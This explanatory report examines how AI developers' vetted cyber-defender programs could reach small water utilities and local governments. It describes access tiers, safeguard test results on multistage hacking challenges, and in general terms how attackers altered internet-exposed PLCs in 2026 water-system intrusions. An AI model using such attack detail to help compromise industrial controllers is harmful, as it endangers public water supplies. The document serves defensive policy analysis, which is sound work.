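# How Frontier AI Developers Can Extend Defender Access Programs to Small, Under-Resourced Operators

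## What are defender access programs, and why are small operators hard to reach?

A defender access program is one in which an AI developer gives vetted security workers earlier, cheaper or less restricted use of models that are good at finding software flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), had such programs running by the spring of 2026. Most participants are security teams at large companies, government cyber agencies, firms that test other organisations' defences, and maintainers of widely used free software.

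Small water utilities, rural hospitals, electric cooperatives and county governments also depend on computers that attackers can break into, and some of those computers control the flow of water or electricity. Few of these operators have anyone on staff who could direct an AI model in security work. Whether developers can extend their programs to these operators depends partly on what the programs offer now and whom they were designed to serve.

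### Why developers restrict these models

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do things the owner never meant to allow. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The software's maker usually writes the patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Until they do, anyone who knows about the flaw can write an exploit, a working method of abusing it.

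Finding vulnerabilities takes the same skill whether the finder wants to fix them or exploit them. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's generally available models block most cyber work, including some that is harmless.

Anthropic went further with one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced the model, which had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's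 account to full control of the machine. Anthropic says the model did nearly all of this without human steering. These are a developer's claims about its own product, though the maintainers have patched the flaws in these examples.

Giving defenders such a model early lets them find and fix flaws that attackers will soon be able to find too. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards.

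The argument only works if defenders use their head start to fix flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A large software company can assign engineers to that work, but an operator with no engineers benefits only when the product's maker releases a patch and someone installs it.

Restriction also hinders honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described defenders meeting high refusal rates across the frontier models, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relayed a complaint from security researchers that even vetted access leaves them behind attackers who strip the guardrails from freely downloadable models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that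 the companies now help decide which defenders may use the best tools. This matters a good deal to small operators, because the selection rules determine whether they are considered at all.

### Anthropic: Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Project Glasswing's first cohort had roughly 50 partners. They included eleven named outside organisations, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models and another $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits run out, partners pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they send to the model and $125 per million it generates.

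On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, from industries mostly missing from the first cohort, such as power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and noted that the company declined to name the newcomers. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

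Anthropic chose organisations whose codebase, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, because one fix at a software vendor reaches every customer who installs it. But a water system with 10,000 customers falls short of that figure by a factor of ten thousand, and it usually has no codebase of its own to scan because it runs software that others wrote. Water companies did join in June, but their names are not public, so outsiders cannot check their size. The selection criterion suggests vendors and very large utilities.

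According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. The number of flaws fixed, and the number of small operators who have since installed the fixes, would better measure protection.

Access was also less reliable than the announcements suggested. During the summer, the US government ordered all access suspended to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to Fable 5, a version for the general public that blocks dual-use cyber work. Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* reported that both were still unavailable when OpenAI next expanded its own program. Mythos 5 was back by late August. Most of Glasswing's partners can fall back on their own security staff during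 such a gap, but a county office that had come to rely on one developer's model could not.

On 6 October Anthropic folded Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, a scheme dating from April that gives vetted security workers models with fewer blocks. The merged program has three tiers, and OpenAI's program, described below, has two:

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
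| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals, including operators of critical infrastructure |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations only, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users each, after a review with the US government |
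| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Finding vulnerabilities, code review, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research and exploit testing with specialised models | Individuals and organisations whose authorised work requires it |

Glasswing's members moved to Specialized Access. That tier is meant for organisations that can meet the conditions in Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026): background checks on staff, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, and phishing-resistant logins.

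Defense Access requires much less. An organisation verifies its identity, describes its security work, and attests that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, it must also use phishing-resistant logins and may no longer use long-lived keys. Anthropic aims to answer within two days and advises that this tier suits most operators of critical infrastructure, so a small utility can in principle apply.

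Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each challenge per access tier. Without verified access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded. Because the challenges were offensive, the results are weak evidence of how well Defense Access serves someone who wants to know whether a firewall is out of date.

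### OpenAI: from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement more gradually. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cyber capability under its own risk framework (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). By April it was running a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. On April 30, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), it limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders.

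Daybreak, the successor, at first kept the old name for one of its levels. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* listed "GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber" for ordinary defensive work and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, for simulated attacks. On 10 August, OpenAI replaced these levels with the two tiers in the table.

In OpenAI's ordinary service, filters around the model screen cyber requests, and the model itself has learned to refuse some of them. The Blue tier removes the filters, while the Red tier supplies a different model trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test made of requests for advanced work, such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's mainline model, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% under Blue, while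 GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red. Researchers who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable may therefore find Blue too restrictive. A utility checking its own settings would rarely make such requests, so the choice of tier is probably not the main obstacle for small operators.

OpenAI controls entry to both tiers with identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and limits on use. Since 1 September it has also required every individual account to use a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in. In November it gave a limited number of Red customers access to a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, and announced a partnership with Dragos, a firm that specialises in securing industrial systems.

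OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on 3 September 2026, is the offer that comes closest to small operators. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and aimed to have defenders use it up within six months, by about early March 2027. It gave priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Eligible organisations register their interest on OpenAI's *Daybreak* page. The package also includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), a security body for state and local governments, and more than 35 products and services in which partner firms build OpenAI's models into tools for enterprises. It follows an offer of up to $1 million in credits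 and help for states and utilities, made after attacks on American water systems in the summer.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. It also reports OpenAI's statement that the participants in its second meeting of utilities together serve more than half the American population. That figure covers only the utilities that attended, and a few dozen big-city systems could account for much of it even if tens of thousands of small ones did not attend.

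Elsewhere the early users have been large and expert. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reported that NATO was using up to 300 billion tokens a month, and that national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland had access. The Polish case shows how such work can help people who never use a model. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, directed OpenAI's models to search the operating system of MikroTik's network routers for vulnerabilities, and tested the results on real devices. It found six, MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. The fixes protect a router only if someone installs the update.

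Google and Microsoft joined Glasswing as launch partners, and their cloud platforms also offer customers Anthropic's verified access. This helps only organisations that already buy and manage cloud services.

### Who the small operators are

A low-capacity recipient is an organisation that runs an essential service but lacks the staff, time or money to operate a security model and act on its findings. Size is only a proxy for this, since a small utility with a good contractor may cope well while a mid-sized county may not.

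Water best shows the scale of the problem, though published counts differ because they count different things. Under American law, a public water system can be publicly or privately owned and needs only 15 connections, or 25 people served on at least 60 days a year, so a campground with its own well can qualify. Community water systems are the narrower class that serves the same people all year. The Environmental Protection Agency, the federal regulator, counts about 150,000 public water systems. About 50,000 of them are community systems, and roughly nine in ten of those serve 10,000 people or fewer. There are also some 16,000 publicly owned wastewater plants. Counts of utilities differ again, since one company may run several systems. At a conference covered by MeriTalk (2026), Philip Stupak, a former assistant national cyber director, spoke of approximately 100,000 water districts, a number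 that matches none of the official categories.

Community water systems are the sensible measure for an access program because they supply the places where people live, and around 45,000 of them are small. In September, OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in Daybreak, including cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. Even if all 2,000 had been small water systems, the program would have reached fewer than one in twenty of the small systems.

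The other difficulty is staffing. Stupak told the same conference that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors. This is an experienced official's description rather than a count, but it fits what is known about local government. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026) cited a 2024 survey in which 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Some of these respondents may have none, and offices with nobody in charge of security seem less likely to answer a security survey, so the true picture may be worse. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have a single IT or security employee, who is busy with day-to-day tasks.

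A utility's one technician also looks after both the office computers and the operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The most common example of OT is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates equipment, for instance by starting a pump when the level in a tank drops. A mistake on a PLC can be more serious than one on an office laptop because it may stop the water supply.

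In June, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Application forms alone seem unlikely to bring them in, because each applicant needs someone who knows the program exists, can meet its conditions, and has time to use it.

### Four ways of reaching them

Developers' worry about misuse and small operators' lack of staff both favour giving operators specific results instead of raw model access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can direct the model, and that the risk is much lower when users receive only a specific result, such as a patch or a security alert. A utility with two technicians can also make better use of a result, because raw access would require its staff to direct the model and judge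 its answers. Developers have four alternatives to raw access.

Developers can work through sector bodies and state agencies. An association that operators already know, such as MS-ISAC or the National Rural Water Association, would hold the access for its members and help them use it.

Developers can send findings instead of tools. The recipient gets a checked report of one weakness that lists the affected equipment and the steps to fix it. The recipient doesn't need an account.

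With a hosted scan, the operator doesn't even need an up-to-date list of its equipment. A developer or public body examines the operator's devices and login pages that are reachable from the internet, working from outside the network, and reports what it finds.

Or someone else can operate the tools. Under managed detection and response, for example, an outside firm watches a customer's systems for intrusions and helps stop them, using the frontier model as one of its tools.

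## Why does raw model access do little for a small operator?

Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue both give recipients raw model access and leave them to direct the model and judge its answers. This is the easiest kind of help for a developer to provide, because the recipient does the rest of the work. The alternatives all require more from the developer, so they make sense only if access alone achieves little.

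### One utility, two employees

A hypothetical but ordinary town water system serves 3,000 people and has two employees. One is a licensed operator who runs the treatment plant and takes the water samples. The other repairs pumps, reads meters and looks after the computers. An integrator, the engineering firm that installed the controllers, comes out when something breaks.

The two employees first have to hear about the offer. OpenAI announced its subsidised access on its website and the security press reported it, but neither employee has much reason to read those sources. If a notice does reach them, they still have to work out that a program described in terms of cyber models and vulnerabilities is relevant to their pumps.

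Vetting is probably the easiest step, though Defense Access asks applicants to describe their security work, and these two do almost none. If an outside IT company controls the town's logins, it will have to set up the stronger ones and will bill for its time. Changing the access keys each week is a small chore, but it is easy to forget when a water main bursts.

Next they need a list of their equipment. OpenAI puts an inventory at the start of Daybreak's working cycle, before finding, confirming, assigning and repairing flaws. Our utility's list may be a spreadsheet from the last upgrade, and it may well omit the cellular modem that the integrator added later. Such links are common because, as Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* explains, they let a small staff watch a distant tank, receive an alarm at night, or have a vendor diagnose a fault without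 a site visit. A model can't list equipment it has no connection to, so somebody has to drive to the well house and read the labels.

The utility's staff must also give the model something to examine. With no code of its own, the utility can offer firewall settings, perhaps the modem's configuration, and the project files that set when each controller starts a pump, though the only current copies of those may be on the integrator's laptop. Connecting a model to the live control network would give it more to examine, but is a much bigger decision. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its foreign counterparts, advises operators to assess the business case first and to manage the risks to their data and from their vendors. Two people who also run a treatment plant won't write that assessment,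 so they will upload a few files, and the model will have only what they thought to export.

The model returns a list of findings, some of which will be wrong. For each one, someone has to locate the device, read its software version, look up the manufacturer's security notice and decide whether an attacker could reach the device. This checking is the step that most needs an experienced person, and inexperienced staff will be tempted to believe the whole list or ignore it.

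The utility usually can't fix a real vulnerability itself, and usage credits don't pay for repairs or replacement equipment. The integrator has the programming software and knows how the plant fits together, so the utility has to ask it for a quote, get the town council to approve the spending, and wait until the integrator has a free week. If the manufacturer no longer supports the device, there is no patch to install, and a replacement may have to wait for next year's budget.

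Finally, someone has to confirm that the repair worked. They need to check from outside the network that the device no longer responds to unauthorized users, and check on site that the pump still starts and the alarm still sounds. The staff can do the on-site check but probably not the outside one.

The following budget uses assumed figures to show how the hours might add up. In this example, the model returns 40 findings, and six of them need a repair.

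| Step | Assumption | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read the offer, apply, set up logins | One-off | 10 |
| List the equipment | 8 sites at 3 hours | 24 |
| Export files and run the model | One-off | 10 |
| Judge the findings | 40 at 90 minutes | 60 |
| Arrange repairs with the integrator | 6 at 3 hours | 18 |
| Confirm the repairs | 6 at 2 hours | 12 |
| **Total** | | **134** |

If the two employees can spare four hours a week between them, this work takes about 33 weeks. OpenAI wants defenders to use up its $1 billion in six months, and at that pace the two employees would have only 104 hours. The job would take 17 weeks at eight hours a week, or 26 weeks at four hours a week with half as many findings.

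A better model would save less than half of the work. Even if every finding were correct and took no time to check, 74 hours would remain for paperwork, site visits and dealing with the integrator. The integrator's bill is a separate cost.

### Most of the weaknesses are not coding errors

Even a utility with spare hours would find that the tools suit a different kind of organisation, one with a codebase to work on. In the University of Illinois' *OpenAI's Daybreak Bets on Agentic Cyber Defense* (2026), Daniel Alabi, who teaches electrical and computer engineering, told an interviewer that GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed most useful for finding bugs, proposing patches, running tests and trying again across real codebases.

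OpenAI's strongest published results come from people with expertise in the software being fixed. In the Patch the Planet project, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits apply OpenAI's models to open-source software. OpenAI reports 65 projects under review, 1,885 issues raised and 661 patches produced, of which the projects' maintainers have accepted 458, or about seven in ten. These maintainers wrote the software, could judge the patches, and could release them to users themselves. Even so, OpenAI paid for expert reviewers so that maintainers would not be overwhelmed by unchecked reports.

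A small utility's worst weaknesses tend to lie in how its equipment is connected. The security firm Tenable, cited in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026), traces repeated break-ins at small utilities to control systems that staff run through consumer remote-access programs such as TeamViewer, and to controllers exposed directly to the internet. Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026), also points to old equipment and weak credentials, and says that together these make fairly basic attack techniques a real danger to operations.

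None of these problems requires an undiscovered flaw. A controller that takes commands from anyone who connects to it may be working as its maker intended, because the maker expected it to sit on a closed network. Default passwords are printed in manuals. A model might well find ten new flaws in an unsupported device, but the utility could still only isolate or replace it.

Where equipment does have hidden flaws, the maker's fixes can still reach small customers, as with the MikroTik routers. Models can also help with work that isn't code, such as explaining a government advisory or drafting a clear request to the integrator, but an ordinary commercial model can probably do most of that without vetted access.

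### The water attacks of July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. They attacked the equipment that runs the water supply, not the utilities' office computers. Most of the confirmed cases involved technology for remotely monitoring and controlling equipment, including programmable logic controllers (PLCs), according to the state's technology agency, Minnesota IT Services, in CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*.

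Of the four cities that described what happened to them, Braham, a rural community north of Minneapolis, was hit hardest. Its workers noticed on the Monday that the well feeding the water tower had stopped working properly. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible in the meantime, but nobody lost service because the tower holds about two days' supply.

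The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) describes the other three cases. Plymouth had trouble with cellular communications at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automated controls but kept the water flowing. Maple Plain declared a local state of emergency to support its response.

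Michigan also disclosed attacks on nine systems, and by 10 August roughly 12 states had reported such activity. Some of these attacks did more harm than those in Minnesota. In early September, Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers had in many cases locked operators out of their networks, leading to several temporary water shutoffs. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reported changes in water pressure and precautionary advice to boil water in some towns, but described the overall disruption as limited.

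Nobody had formally attributed the attacks when these accounts appeared. Tenable suspected CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, because the methods resembled its earlier attacks on small utilities. Federal investigators were looking at Iran too, but they were also considering whether someone else had tried to make the attacks look Iranian. On 20 August, Jones (2026) wrote of suspected Iran-linked groups in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, and Iran's involvement was still only suspected in early September.

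Federal agencies had described a very similar campaign four days before the Minnesota attacks. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an April advisory that the FBI and six other agencies updated on 22 July, explains how intruders got into controllers made by Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. The intruders rented servers, ran the manufacturers' own programming software on them, and connected to misconfigured, internet-facing controllers. They copied the project files, altered or deleted parts of them, and falsified what operators saw on their screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning.

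The agencies did not connect this campaign to Minnesota, and the state has not said which products or weaknesses the attackers used there. Any account of what would have stopped them is therefore partly a guess. Still, the recoveries and the official advice suggest that fairly basic help would be useful.

Taking controllers off the public internet would probably have helped most. Federal officials urged utilities to do this as soon as possible, and Braham did it after the attack, which suggests that its system had been reachable from the internet before. The agencies recommend putting a gateway and firewall between the controller and the internet, and advise utilities to work with their integrators to do so. Owners of Rockwell controllers can also visit the site and, without spending money, turn a physical switch on the device to the "run" position, which is meant to block remote changes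 to its program.

Once the attackers were inside, Braham's 90-minute recovery depended on a working backup, and South St. Paul's uninterrupted service depended on staff who knew how to run the plant by hand. A security model provides neither, though staff could use one to draft the manual operating procedure.

A frontier model could have been useful in the clean-up. At one American victim, the FBI found a malicious project file that kept the controller's normal program and added instructions overriding its safe operating limits. These models are good at tedious work like comparing such a file with a clean copy line by line. But someone must have kept a clean copy, and someone who understands the plant must interpret the differences. Two employees who are busy opening valves by hand could not do this, but a state response team or an integrator could do it for many towns.

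Working through findings quickly may matter more in future. On 19 August, NSA (2026) announced a separate advisory about attackers using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the United States. The agency did not link this activity to the July attacks. If attackers can now learn how a controller works in hours, a utility that takes 33 weeks to work through a list of findings will usually be too late.

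### OpenAI's aid to the attacked utilities

The best evidence for direct access comes from the same summer. After the attacks, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical assistance. According to OpenAI, teams used this support to review code and system configurations, check findings, develop patches and confirm fixes while the water systems kept running.

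If that is accurate, frontier models can do useful work on water systems in a crisis without taking the plant offline. It would also mean that some of the work involved code or configurations the models could read, which fits the clean-up tasks described above. The argument that these tools are the wrong kind of help for a water utility would then be too strong.

But OpenAI names no utility and doesn't say how many teams there were or how much aid they used. It also doesn't say whether the "teams" were utility employees, state responders, contractors or its own engineers, which is the detail that matters for a two-person utility. Very few small utilities write patches, so a team that developed one probably had outside help. Help Net Security repeats OpenAI's account without confirmation from anyone who received the aid, and no state or utility appears to have confirmed it publicly.

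The offer also came with technical assistance, so it is not evidence that raw access works. The assistance may mean that OpenAI expected attacked utilities to need people as well as credits. The sum was also modest. Even if only the Minnesota and Michigan systems had shared it, each could have received at most about $25,000.

### What practitioners say and how developers answer

Security practitioners who work with small utilities mostly complain that the help utilities get is in a form they can't use. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust told SiliconANGLE that many small water systems are still "operating below the cyber poverty line" and that any service has to fit their current situation. John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells automated security products, told Axios that guidance and government advisories would not keep pace with attackers. The July advisory partly supports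 his view. The agencies published its first version in April, and in late July the federal cybersecurity agency was still urging utilities to unplug exposed controllers.

Greene was commenting on a managed monitoring service and Gallagher on official advice, not on Daybreak or Anthropic's program. Both work for companies that sell security products. Their point still applies to AI access, because a utility also has to find time to use a model.

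West Yost, a water engineering consultancy, takes a more favourable view. Its *AI Guardrails #4* points out that many smaller utilities have no security operations centre, a team that watches for intrusions, and argues that imperfect AI analysis, used thoughtfully, might be better than what they have now. An imperfect reviewer can be better than none, but the utility would still need someone to use the AI thoughtfully, and West Yost doesn't address the hours that would take.

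Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's information-sharing centre, told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidised access could bring essential capabilities to hospitals at the "last mile". The health sector is among those working with OpenAI on the program.

The developers do not really dispute the criticism. OpenAI wrote in its September announcement that access is only useful if defenders have the training and support to use it. A week earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had backed an open letter that more than 150 organisations joined. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the letter called on frontier AI companies to give defenders their most capable models during major incidents, together with "significant funding, training, and hands-on support", above all for critical infrastructure. OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC pairs access with guided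 training for a first group of public bodies and water systems.

The two sides agree that access needs to come with support. There is some evidence, from before the AI programs existed, on whether training and coaching are enough.

### A free training program for water utilities

The Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit that teaches basic security to small organisations, ran a pilot for water utilities with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, and money from Microsoft. It offered a free course on passwords, software updates, phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away access) and safe file storage, along with a template for responding to an attack. A volunteer or employee at each utility acted as its "cyber leader", and a free coach was available for regular one-to-one meetings. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*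 reports the results:

| Stage | Utilities |
|---|---|
| Target over two years | Up to 200 |
| Submitted an interest form | 113 |
| Began the course | 72 |
| Finished the course | 43 |
| Changed their practice afterwards | Not measured |

The institute reached about a fifth of its target, and four in ten utilities that started did not finish. Those that dropped out gave no reasons. Those that finished blamed a shortage of staff time. Some respondents said they were their utility's only employee, and most utilities that finished took much longer than the planned six weeks.

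To finish, utilities had to submit incident response plans, security policies and equipment lists, and attest that they had trained their employees, 551 people in all. The institute did not measure whether anyone later changed a password or disconnected a device. It asked whether people intended to act, and more than 90% of 57 survey respondents said they probably would. Asked what might stop them, 26 cited a lack of security personnel, 24 funding and 13 guidance.

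The pilot was meant for systems with up to 10,000 customers, but roughly a third of the participants were larger. If the larger systems finished at about the same rate as the smaller ones, as the institute says, only around 29 small and medium-sized systems completed the course, out of some 45,000 in the country.

The institute credits its coaches with much of the success, but its figures don't support this. It says that 76.7% of coached utilities finished, against 23.3% of those that worked alone. Sixty utilities had a coach, and 76.7% of 60 is 46, more than the 43 that finished in total. The percentages do fit if they are shares of the 43 finishers, 33 with a coach and 10 without. In that case, 55% of coached utilities finished (33 of 60), and 83% of those that worked alone (10 of 12). The pilot therefore gives no good evidence that coaching raises completion. It doesn't show that coaching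 does harm either, since only 12 utilities worked alone, and those that decline a coach are probably more confident.

A course on passwords is much less demanding for a utility than directing a security model, so a developer that offers access plus training should expect a smaller share of utilities to enrol and finish than in this pilot. The July attacks, which came after the pilot, may offset this somewhat by making utilities keener to enrol.

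The results differed most clearly by who introduced utilities to the course. The institute phoned more than 1,100 utilities itself and received 161 interest forms (it reports 113 elsewhere), but only a handful of those utilities began the course. Most of the utilities that enrolled and finished had heard about the course from a water association. More than half of the utilities recruited through associations finished, compared with a third of the others.

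## Can sector bodies and state agencies carry the access?

Water associations recruited utilities for the Cyber Readiness Institute's course far more effectively than the institute's own phone calls did, and a developer could use the same relationships. It would vet one body that operators already know, and that body would use the model for many of them.

### How one body can serve many operators

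Suppose a state's water association holds a verified account. Its analyst gets written permission to examine a member's equipment, collects the firewall settings and controller files, and runs the model. The analyst then discards the model's incorrect findings and sends the utility a short list of repairs. The utility doesn't have to apply to the developer for access or direct the model.

The association would handle the application, run the model and judge the findings for the two-person utility. This would cut the utility's work from 134 hours to about 60, which its staff would spend listing equipment, exporting files, and arranging and confirming repairs. At four hours a week, that would take 15 weeks instead of 33, though the integrator's bill would stay the same.

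Judging findings takes the association a lot of staff time. If one utility's findings take 60 hours to judge and an analyst works 1,500 hours a year, each analyst can serve 25 utilities a year. One round for the country's 45,000 or so small community water systems would take 1,800 analysts a full year. The true figure is probably much lower, because many utilities own controllers from the same few manufacturers and an analyst can reuse most of an answer. Still, an association with two security staff can't offer this to everyone.

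In a cheaper arrangement, each member gets raw access through its own account, and the intermediary only trains members and helps them apply.

OpenAI proposed using intermediaries before it offered subsidised access to small operators. In its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, the company wrote that many smaller hospitals, school districts, water utilities and municipalities lack the capacity to operate frontier cyber models themselves. It intended to reach them through managed security service providers (firms that run other organisations' security for a fee), sector-specific organisations, major security vendors, and programs that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks, supports.

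That list does not include state agencies, and the plan treats state and local governments mainly as users who defend their own systems. An agency that wants to serve utilities gets no easier route to access either, since Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

OpenAI's plan generally requires stronger vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models. This favours intermediaries, because a developer could thoroughly vet 50 of them and monitor how each one uses the model, but could not do the same for 45,000 utilities. The plan also gives priority to companies whose work protects thousands or millions of other people. A body with 2,000 member utilities might meet that test, but a single small utility would not.

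### What a suitable intermediary needs

Members have to trust the organization that carries the access, because they will be giving it network diagrams and lists of weaknesses that could embarrass them or help an attacker. They also have to believe its advice enough to ask a town council for money.

An intermediary needs technical staff who, between them, can tell a real vulnerability from a false one and know what happens to a pump when a setting changes. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many operators need more workers who understand the physical systems they defend. An intermediary staffed by specialists in office networks would have the same gap.

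A sector body or state agency that carries the access needs authority to act. A signed agreement is enough to let it examine a utility's equipment, but getting a weakness fixed may take money, a contractor or an order, and many of these bodies can supply none of the three.

A sector body or state agency that carries the access must have secure systems, because an attacker who broke into them could read the weaknesses of every operator it serves. It also needs lasting funding. A utility's equipment changes and new flaws appear, so a check paid for by a one-year grant is soon out of date.

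Judged this way, each type of intermediary has a different weak point. These ratings are based on how the bodies are organised, since nobody has measured them side by side.

| Intermediary | Members' trust | Technical staff | Authority to act | Secure systems | Lasting funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed security provider | Good among its customers | Strong, though few know industrial equipment | Under contract | Usually good | Fees that small operators may not afford |
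| Sector body | Usually its main strength | Varies widely | Can only advise | Varies | Dues or grants |
| Security vendor | Mixed, because it has products to sell | Strong in its own field | Under contract | Usually good | Depends on the company's priorities |
| CISA and programs it supports | Mixed | Skilled but stretched | Mostly advice | Usually good | Depends on Congress |
| State agency | Mixed, because it may also inspect | Varies by state | Can require, pay for and carry out repairs | Varies by state | State budget |

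Managed providers do well on most of this, but their price is a problem. Vendors can give their services away, but so far they have done this for few operators. In October, the consulting firm Accenture (2026) announced a foundation with Dragos and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. In its first phase, the foundation will give up to 500 utilities free software, hardware, installation and training, with about $10 million in initial funding and services. That is roughly $20,000 per utility, and it covers people and equipment, which usage credits can't. But Accenture estimates that more than 50,000 organisations fall under the foundation's revenue limit of $100 million a year, so the first phase can reach at most 1% of them.

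CISA offers free tools and expert advice nationwide. But its new strategy, which MeriTalk summarised in October, prioritises infrastructure whose disruption would do the most harm to public health, the economy and national security. A town system with 3,000 customers will rarely be a priority under that strategy. CISA also no longer supports MS-ISAC, the program that would have best suited OpenAI's plan.

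### OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC

The Center for Internet Security announced its pilot with OpenAI on 3 September 2026. Participants come from state, local, tribal and territorial governments and from operators of critical infrastructure, and the center wants a mix of sizes, regions and levels of security experience.

The participants will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses, check whether they are real, rank them and help fix them. The work follows the CIS Critical Security Controls, the center's list of recommended protections, so it should also cover the ordinary weaknesses most common at small utilities, such as poor passwords and missing updates.

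Cybersecurity Dive reports that the pilot will last six months, so it should end in about March 2027 if it started promptly. Neither organisation has said how many participants there are or how many are small, and neither appears to have published results.

Participants in the pilot use the models themselves, with training and hands-on help, so it mainly tests raw access with coaching. It can't show whether MS-ISAC could run a model for its members. MS-ISAC could probably try this on a modest scale, since the Center for Internet Security lists a 24-hour security operations center and incident response among the benefits of membership. MS-ISAC's analysts already review suspicious activity for local governments, and judging a model's findings is related work.

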